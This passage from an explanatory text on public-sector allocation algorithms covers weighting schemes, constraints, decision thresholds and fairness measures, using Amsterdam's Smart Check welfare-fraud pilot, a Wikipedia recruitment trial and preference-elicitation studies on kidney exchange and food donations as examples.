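Some inputs also add little. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied German labour records to see which information helps an employment office find people at risk of being out of work for a year or more. Of the five groups of facts available, a person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the gain, and the other groups added comparatively little. If the housing office found that doctors' letters also added little, it could leave them out, which would ease the conflict between need and confidentiality. It should first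 check whose ranks would change, because the letters may matter a great deal for a few households whose illness appears in no other record.

### The weights

An office with several criteria needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is a weighted sum. If household i has scores s₁ᵢ to sₖᵢ on k criteria, then

priorityᵢ = w₁s₁ᵢ + w₂s₂ᵢ + … + wₖsₖᵢ

where each w is the weight of one criterion. The system selects the households whose priorities add up to the largest total, subject to the constraints, such as the number of flats.

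Suppose two flats are vacant and four households are waiting. Each household has scores between 0 and 1 for need, expected benefit and waiting time. The last two columns give each household's priority under two sets of weights, which are listed in the same order as the scores.

| Household | Need | Expected benefit | Waiting time | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
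| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.64** | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | **0.70** |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.72** | 0.68 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.56 | **0.72** |

With the first set, which emphasises need, C and A get the flats. With the second, which emphasises benefit, D and B get them. The facts about the four households are the same in both cases, but no household gets a flat in both.

A's lead under the first set is also easily reversed. If the office moves 0.03 of weight from need to expected benefit, B overtakes A by 0.626 to 0.622. Before adopting any weights, an office should find out how small a change would alter the outcome, and have a person review the cases near the cutoff.

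The requirement should specify the scale of each score as well as its weight, because changing either can change who gets a flat. Suppose the waiting-time score is the number of years waited divided by ten, so A has waited two years and C nine. If a programmer instead divided by five and capped the result at 1, the first set of weights would give C 0.74, B 0.72 and A 0.68. A would then lose its flat to B, although the weights were unchanged.

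A strict order of priorities uses no weights. The system ranks households by need and uses the next criterion only to break ties. In the example, this gives the flats to A and C, as the first set of weights does. But if B's need were 0.71 instead of 0.6, the strict order would put B ahead of C because of a difference of 0.01, although C has waited four years longer. The weighted sum would still rank C ahead of B. An office that uses a strict order must therefore measure need very precisely.

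Strict priority orders also have side effects when an office applies them to whole groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compared a strict order with a rule that gives each group a fixed share of the places. They used shelter figures from a large North American city and assumed housing for only 5% of the people in shelters. When families came before single adults, 5.5% of refugee claimants would have received housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. The rule did not mention refugee claimants, but they were more likely than others to be in families.

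A policymaker may consider a gap of about one percentage point acceptable, but to someone in the less favoured group, it means that people in the other group have a 26% better chance. Giving 70% of the places to families and 30% to single adults cut this relative gap to 13%. Moon and Guha chose those shares arbitrarily, so the figure only illustrates how dividing the places can narrow the gap. Such a division still matters to the housing office, because if more than 200 new families joined its list every year, the man at the station would never get a flat under a strict rule of "families first".

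### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint takes effect before the system compares any totals. Suppose the housing office keeps the second set of weights but adds a rule that any household with a need score of 0.85 or more comes first. Only A qualifies, so A gets one flat, though it would have come last without the rule. D has the highest priority among the rest and gets the other flat.

Such a rule gives no help to a household at 0.84, so caseworkers who know the threshold may be tempted to round up. The weights may also stop affecting who gets a flat. If 200 of the 3,000 households reached 0.85, they would fill every flat that falls vacant in a year. Before adopting a hard rule, an office should count how many past cases it would have covered.

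Some hard constraints come from outside the institution. Johnston and colleagues note that in Los Angeles, the funding for certain supportive flats restricts them to veterans or to people with HIV or AIDS, whatever an applicant's score. Hard constraints can also conflict. If two households have an absolute right to a ground-floor flat and only one is vacant, no allocation can satisfy both rights, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

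A soft constraint enters the calculation as a penalty. For example, adapting a flat for A might leave it empty for 40 days, ten more than the office allows. Under the first set of weights, a penalty of 0.01 points per extra day would lower A's priority from 0.64 to 0.54, and B would get the flat. A penalty of 0.001 points per extra day would lower A's priority only to 0.63, and A would still get the flat. The size of the penalty determines how much lost rent the office will accept to house someone in greater need.

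Even an ordinary budget limit can favour some people over others. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) models outreach workers who visit homes at risk of eviction. The first visit in a neighbourhood uses more of the budget than each further visit there, which uses one unit. If the first visit uses five units and the budget is 20, workers can visit 16 homes in one neighbourhood or one home in each of four neighbourhoods. A programme that maximises visits will therefore miss a household at high risk in an otherwise secure area.

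### The threshold

Suppose the software estimates the probability p that a household is in danger this week, and recommends a home visit when p is above a threshold. A visit to a household that turns out to be safe has a cost F, for a false alarm. Failing to visit one that is in danger has a cost M, for a miss. A visit is the better choice when the expected cost of not going exceeds the expected cost of going:

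p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If the office judges a miss to be nine times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If it judges them equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. For a fraud investigation that stops a family's income, a false alarm may well be the worse error, and if it is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9.

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten households with a score of 0.1 is in danger. It also requires somebody to compare the two errors on a single scale, even though the office pays for a wasted visit and the household suffers if nobody comes when it is in danger. An office that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

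In practice, capacity often determines the threshold. In the general model that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use, the planner sets the threshold to select as many people as the programme can serve. An office can work backwards from such a threshold to find how it is implicitly weighing missed cases against wasted visits. If the housing office has only enough staff to visit households scoring above 0.4, it is acting as though a missed household were only 1.5 times as bad as a wasted visit. The director could show the city council that number when asking for more caseworkers.

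### The outputs

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, an organisation can also adopt a one-sided rule, which lets the software act on a score without human approval in one direction but not the other. Nowak (2026) states such a rule in *AllotNet*, a model intended to learn how people would share out humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". The reasoning is that software can change the work quickly where a mistake would waste a trip, but should change it slowly where a mistake would deprive someone of aid.

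An organisation can follow this rule fully and still harm people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the software rejected nobody, but selection for review stopped a family's payments. The hospital software also rejected nobody, but it gave doctors no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile. A housing office with 200 flats a year effectively refuses an applicant by placing them at number 2,900 in the queue.

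The rule should therefore cover what happens to people while they wait. The housing office could require that no application changes status before a caseworker has decided on it, and that a caseworker reads every file within six months, whatever its rank. A tester could submit 500 files with the lowest possible scores to confirm that none triggers a letter, then check when caseworkers opened real files from the bottom of the list.

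Human review may also correct less than its designers hope. In the hospital programme, doctors and other staff had the final say, but they mostly followed the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients at random within each band of risk scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%.

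### Value-sensitive algorithm design on Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, propose a method for bringing stakeholders' values into these technical choices. Designers first find out what stakeholders want, then build prototypes that reflect it. They agree with the community on how to run a trial, and revise the software during the trial in response to comments. Finally, they evaluate whether people accept the system, whether it is accurate, and how it affects the community.

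The team tried the method on WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's articles on a topic such as medicine or military history. Many of these groups were short of members, so the team built software to recommend newcomers to invite. The team asked organisers what they looked for in a recruit, and 59 members of 17 projects replied.

Their answers shaped several of the entry points. Organisers preferred experienced editors, but Wikipedia as a whole also needs to keep beginners, so the software ranked the two groups separately. Some organisers cared only about shared interests, but earlier research had found that personal connections also help newcomers to stay. The team therefore built two algorithms that ranked people by interests and two by relationships. Organisers did not want software to send invitations, so it only gave them a list of people with explanations, and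 they chose whom to invite.

The team made other changes once the system was running. Organisers noticed that the first batch of recommendations included people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, and the team added a filter to exclude them. After the second batch, it raised the threshold for one of the algorithms, which then recommended only people who had made at least five edits on the project's topic in the previous month.

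Over six months, the software made 385 recommendations, and organisers sent 100 invitations. They invited 47% of the people recommended by the simplest algorithm, which counted recent edits on the topic, and between 16% and 28% of those recommended by the other three. They invited experienced and inexperienced newcomers at nearly the same rate.

Newcomers' editing usually drops off quickly. Among experienced newcomers whom an organiser invited, contributions to the project fell by 19% over the period measured, compared with 62% among similar newcomers who received no message. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may reflect organisers picking the most promising candidates. Organisers' invitations made no measurable difference to inexperienced newcomers, and a standard invitation from the researchers made no measurable difference to either group.

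The trial shows that comments from users can change a filter, a threshold and a ranking rule within months. *Keeping Community in the Loop*, by Smith, Yu and colleagues, later applied the same approach to a machine-learning system that Wikipedia's community built for itself. In the trial, Zhu and colleagues surveyed only the organisers, who would use the software, and relied on earlier research for the views of the newcomers it would rank. That did little harm on Wikipedia, where anyone can join a project without an invitation. But they also suggest the method for software that assesses the risk of reoffending or child abuse, where the people being scored have far more to lose and cannot simply bypass the system.

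## Amsterdam's attempt to build fairness into a welfare screening model

Amsterdam tried most of these methods on welfare applicants, who could not bypass the system. The city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal became public. It set measurable aims, picked a type of model that people can read, consulted welfare recipients, chose a formula for fairness and tested the software against it. It also let journalists examine the model, so outsiders can follow this attempt in far more detail than usual.

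### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to send it to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

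Smart Check would eventually take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, outperform its caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The city could check most of these aims by counting, but it had to define bias before it could check for it.

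The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In its simplest form, with the 15 inputs that Amsterdam used, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where p is the estimated probability that an application deserves investigation, b is a constant and each f is the curve for one input. For example, the curve for the number of past addresses might stay flat up to three and then climb. Anyone with the model can plot the curves and see what raised a particular applicant's score. They cannot see from the curves whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group, because that requires data on outcomes.

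The model's inputs included assets, income, housing situation, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Smart Check was a decision-support system that recommended an investigation when an application's score was above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

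The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation worthy". In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate how common problems are.

As a rough illustration of the effect, suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower rate gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%, so an official would be wrong to read the score as "more likely than not".

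The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. It consulted Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam. Ghebreab warned that a model trained on such labels could reproduce caseworkers' past bias against an ethnic group.

### The Participation Council's advice to stop

The Participation Council was an official body of up to 15 people that advised Amsterdam on work and welfare, whether or not the city had asked. Its members included benefit recipients and advocates from interest groups. They were representatives of decision subjects, either because they were decision subjects themselves or because they had a mandate from them. One longtime member, Anke van der Vliet, helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

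*Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the Participation Council's input as valuable. City staff first presented the project to the council's members in autumn 2021. According to the account, staff explained the software's purpose, its data and parameters, the bias analysis and how caseworkers' jobs would change, then answered questions. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

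In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It said that treating year of birth, among other variables, as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it argued, processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. Smart Check also looked for significant errors, so the share of applications it could properly have flagged was probably higher than 3%. But the objection does not depend on the exact figure, since the software would still process every applicant's data to find a minority with problems.

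The Participation Council had called for refusal, a decision not to build or use a system at all. The city instead removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, reduced the total number of inputs and continued with the project. It treated the council's advice as consultation, in which an institution asks for people's views but keeps the whole decision. The council then stopped engaging with the project.

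Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have approved it and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right, but two of their objections, about proportionality and democratic control, could not be answered by changing the list of inputs. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. City council member Elisabeth IJmker said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

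### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports published percentages for how the city's first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They imply the following numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group, after rounding:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
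| False negatives (FN): not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Each of four common measures of fairness calls a model fair if a certain percentage is the same for both groups:

| Measure | What it asks | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | How often does the model flag people in this group? | (TP + FP) / everyone | 346/1,000 = 35% | 531/1,000 = 53% |
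| False discovery rate | When it flags someone, how often is it wrong? | FP / (TP + FP) | 137/346 = 40% | 177/531 = 33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | FP / everyone | 137/1,000 = 14% | 177/1,000 = 18% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with sound applications does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 137/530 = 26% | 177/403 = 44% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were wrongly flagged.

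The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure because a needless investigation harms the person who undergoes it, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, for choosing a fairness measure. A team first decides whether it is concerned about who gets selected or about errors. If the concern is errors, the team considers whether it trusts its labels and whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. For a punitive intervention, such as a fraud investigation, the relevant errors are false positives. The team then decides whose risk of a false positive to equalise across groups: everyone in each group (the false positive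 share), the people flagged (the false discovery rate) or those who did nothing wrong (the false positive rate).

The false positive share is more practical to use than the false positive rate. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had sound applications, and an office that investigates only flagged applicants never learns this.

But people using the tree can reach different answers. Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam used it for a model that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals, and they picked the false positive rate. They reasoned that investigations are a burden, so the people who matter most are those who gave no cause for one. The same reasoning seems to apply to welfare applicants.

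Under the tree's step about labels, a team that does not trust its labels should avoid all the error measures and use a different test, such as whether changing a person's nationality would change the result. Amsterdam had admitted that Smart Check's labels were subjective, but it still chose a measure that depends on those labels being correct.

The handbook advises teams to define fairness together with a representative sample of the people a model may affect. It appeared in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council told the city to stop.

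### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A group's true rate is the share of its applications that deserve investigation. In the figures above, it is 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both are far higher than the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so these figures do not represent applications in general.

The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same mistakes but divide them by different numbers. For any group, therefore,

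false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If the proportion of sound applications differs between two groups, a model can equalise either the false positive share (wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants) or the false positive rate (wrongly flagged applicants as a share of those with sound applications), but not both, unless it wrongly flags no one. Smart Check would have been fair by the city's definition if the city had reduced the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. But only 403 per 1,000 non-Dutch applications were sound, compared with 530 per 1,000 Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch person with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch person.

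The false positive share also equals the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. Two groups with the same false positive share can therefore have the same false discovery rate only if the model flags them equally often.

Perfect equality on all four measures is mathematically impossible, but bias can still be reduced on all of them at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict between the measures by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If the first model had flagged 400 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 instead of 531, and 140 of those wrongly, the gap between the groups would have narrowed on every measure, though the model would have missed 337 non-Dutch applications worth investigating instead of 243.

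These true rates are based on judgements by city staff. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is due to their bias. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly that no reliable record exists of who commits benefit fraud, and that differences between groups often reflect past and continuing discrimination.

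### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022, the city ran its first model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely if they had a non-Western rather than a Western nationality. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented bias by nationality, just as leaving out race had not prevented racial bias in the hospital software. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

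The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. A model learns by reducing its errors on past cases, and reweighting makes some of those cases count for more than others. The city gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western nationals whose cases had not. It gave less weight to the other cases.

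In the standard version of this technique, each weight is the number of such cases there would be if nationality and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Here is an invented example with 1,000 past cases, of which 520 were worth investigating:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 312 | 1.30 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 288 | 0.80 |
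| Non-Western, worth investigating | 280 | 208 | 0.74 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 120 | 192 | 1.60 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, the figure was 52% for both, so the model gained much less from inputs that stand in for nationality.

In testing, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The city's internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. De Koning took the results as justification to continue.

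The correction widened disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this difference also grew. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected more generally, writing to officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. An auditor can check some of these combinations, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare, which makes unfair treatment harder to detect.

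### The live pilot

The pilot began in spring 2023, and Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. This time, the people it flagged could face real investigations.

Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review found that the model failed on both of its main criteria. It increased the number of investigations when it was supposed to reduce them, and it was no better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved investigation. Bias also reappeared, in the opposite direction from the first test. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants.

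Problems were so common in the training data that a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had chosen its weights to balance the model's mistakes on past cases, and those weights may overcorrect when the model is used on different people.

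The city's own account of the pilot is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The evaluators could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

Both accounts can be correct about bias. Suppose the model had scored 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The 1,600 applications may therefore have been too few to tell whether the model was biased, and an inconclusive result does not show that it was fair.

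The accounts of performance are harder to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results from caseworkers. MIT Technology Review, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the software. In its account, the city does not say how much false positives decreased or how the evaluators measured the decrease.

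The journalists' version has more detailed evidence behind it. City officials ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on the real data and sent back totals for each group, and they had little reason to make their own model look worse. But nobody outside the city could check the individual records, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

The sources differ even on the pilot's dates. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. A phased start may explain part of the difference, since MIT Technology Review describes a launch with a limited set of applicants, while Lighthouse Reports refers to the months when the model checked every incoming application. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but the other accounts agree that the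 city stopped it in November 2023.

### Safeguard or return to biased caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, although De Koning conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed to end the project on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

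The safeguards arguably worked. The city tested its model without consequences for applicants, compared the pilot with aims it had set in advance and stopped when the model missed them. The tax authorities in the childcare benefits scandal did none of this in time. But the Participation Council had advised Amsterdam to stop 20 months earlier, before any applicant faced an investigation on the software's recommendation. Van der Vliet said that the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for that advice. The council's objections about privacy and democratic control would have applied even if the model had passed every test.

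Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, saw the end of the pilot differently, as a return to caseworkers whose selections the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The pilot had shown the same pattern, so ending it did not help the groups that caseworkers were already wrongly flagging. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

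The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times. In an unfinished letter to the city council from around spring 2024, city officials listed general precautions, such as having a second person check every decision and offering staff a course on working without prejudice. The draft mentions the Smart Check findings only in a note that a reference to them might be added.

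Both readings are correct, but they apply to different decisions. Stopping the pilot was justified because the model led to more investigations without being any better at choosing whom to investigate. But stopping it did not oblige the city to leave the caseworkers' selection process unchanged. Van der Vliet, who opposed the software, agreed that the existing process discriminated too, and said her group had always maintained this.

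The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the final vote, because an evaluation found that it was not functioning properly, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members. The city's executive must give it timely information and expressly weigh its advice, but can still overrule it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, so that other people get a turn.

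Bodaar says that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination went further and urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on such profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. It argues in part that removing sensitive inputs and obvious proxies cannot make a model neutral, because housing, spending and even missed medical appointments also reflect inequality. Smart Check's first test supports that argument, but one failed pilot does not show that every such system must fail.

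Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a position in between. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she concluded in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that fairness measures can reveal a difference between groups but not whether it is justified. She thinks a careful design could work in some cases, but doubts it would be worth the expense and suggests that preventing fraud might be better. De Zwart would instead have the city look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, so that a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

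## Eliciting priorities from stakeholders and combining them into a rule

Amsterdam asked its Participation Council to comment on software that officials were already designing. An organisation can instead collect people's priorities first and calculate the system's weights from them.

Elicitation is a structured way of finding out what people value. It often begins with choices between pairs of cases, because most people can say which of two households they would help first, but few can say whether need should make up 50% or 60% of a housing score. A statistical model turns those choices into scores or weights. Aggregation then combines many people's judgements into one rule.

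### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to analyse such choices. It gives each case a positive score p, and the probability that somebody picks case i over case j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how votes between pairs of patients can be turned into a score for each patient. In its example, 100 people vote on each pair drawn from three patients: 63 would give a kidney to A rather than B, 72 to A rather than C, and 58 to B rather than C. If A's score is set to 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These predict 64, 71 and 59 votes, close to the actual counts. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all three would leave the predictions the same.

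Scores like these cover only the cases that people compared. To rank new cases, the model needs a weight for each feature of a case. If uᵢ is the weighted sum of case i's features and pᵢ = e^uᵢ, the same formula becomes the logit model:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make a person's answers most probable. For example, suppose a caseworker's answers give a weight of 2 to sleeping outdoors and 0.5 to each child. The man at the railway station then scores 2 and the mother with two children scores 1. The model predicts that this caseworker would choose the man 73% of the time.

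### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets tie for the most transplants, so the software needs priorities for choosing among them. Freedman and colleagues note that committees often set such priorities in an opaque and ad hoc way, and they tried using the public's judgements instead.

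The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, which facts about a patient should and should not count. Eighty answers favoured counting age and 10 opposed it. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Having dependents came next, with 18 and 5, but the researchers kept only the top three. The survey instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

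Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These traits make eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each participant judged every pair, taking seven minutes on average. Participants picked the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that profile's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of skin cancer in 6.4%.

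The favourite profile had a score of 1, and the runner-up, a 30-year-old with cancer who rarely drank, had 0.24. These scores mean that about four in five people would choose the first patient over the second, not that people thought the first life four times as important. The researchers also had not asked whether saving two patients of one kind was better than saving three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set with the highest total score from the sets that reach that number.

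In simulations covering five years, the software matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Every profile had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the favourite profile was nearly twice as likely to get one as the least favoured. Almost all of this effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others usually found a match anyway.

Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made little difference. An organisation that uses elicited scores only to break ties can therefore use imprecise ones, provided the order is right. If the housing office added such scores to a weighted sum, the right order would not be enough, because the distances between scores would also affect who gets a flat.

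Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights for real patients. They say a working exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and that whoever sets the priorities should be able to ask experts questions, such as how long someone with skin cancer in remission can expect to live.

### Combining different people's rankings

The kidney study pooled everyone's answers into a single set of scores. A designer can instead fit a separate model to each person, use it to rank the options on that person's behalf, and combine the rankings.

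The Borda count is one way to combine stakeholders' priorities. With m options, each person's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. With three options, the choices get 2, 1 and 0 points.

Suppose ten people at the housing office rank three households, X, Y and Z, for one vacant flat. All eight staff members rank them X, Y, Z, and both residents rank them Z, Y, X. The office can count the points in several ways:

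| Rule for counting | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 8 × 2 = 16 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 2 = 4 | X |
| Staff 50%, residents 50% | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | Three-way tie |
| Staff 40%, residents 60% | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | Z |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row, so whoever sets the group weights determines the result. In this example, the residents' opinions don't affect who wins until their share of the weight reaches half.

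Borda counts can also change when an unrelated option is added. If three people prefer household A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins. If household C then joins the list, the first three people might rank the households A, B, C and the other two B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although nobody has changed their view of A and B. A housing office that recalculated its ranking with every new application would have to explain such reversals to the people who lost a flat.

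Averaging people's weights avoids this problem, because each household's score then depends only on its own features. But averaging can produce a rule that nobody wants. If half the participants give large families a bonus and the other half give them an equal penalty, the average weight is zero and the system ignores family size.

### WeBuildAI and the food charity

The best-documented attempt to apply these methods with an organisation's own stakeholders took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers give it surplus food, which volunteers drive to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff dispatchers chose the recipient for each donation, often for convenience, and 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

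For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing the software with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (a couple who took part together counts as one) and six people from donor organisations. They paid participants $10 an hour. Nearly all participants were white.

No participant took part solely as someone who eats the food. Lee and colleagues left out the recipient organisations' clients, partly because the charity had no contact details for them and because they seldom knew how the food reached them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for these clients, who had the most at stake but no direct say.

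Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The descriptions covered eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since the last donation. A computer fitted a linear model to each person's answers, using a method similar to the logit model. Fifteen participants then wrote their own scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. After that, 13 people answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their first model.

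To check the models, the researchers gave each participant 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Guessing would get about 50% right. The fitted models' accuracy varied more, from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for a food pantry worker. Participants saw graphs of both models, went through the cases where the two disagreed, and chose a model without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose the handwritten rule.

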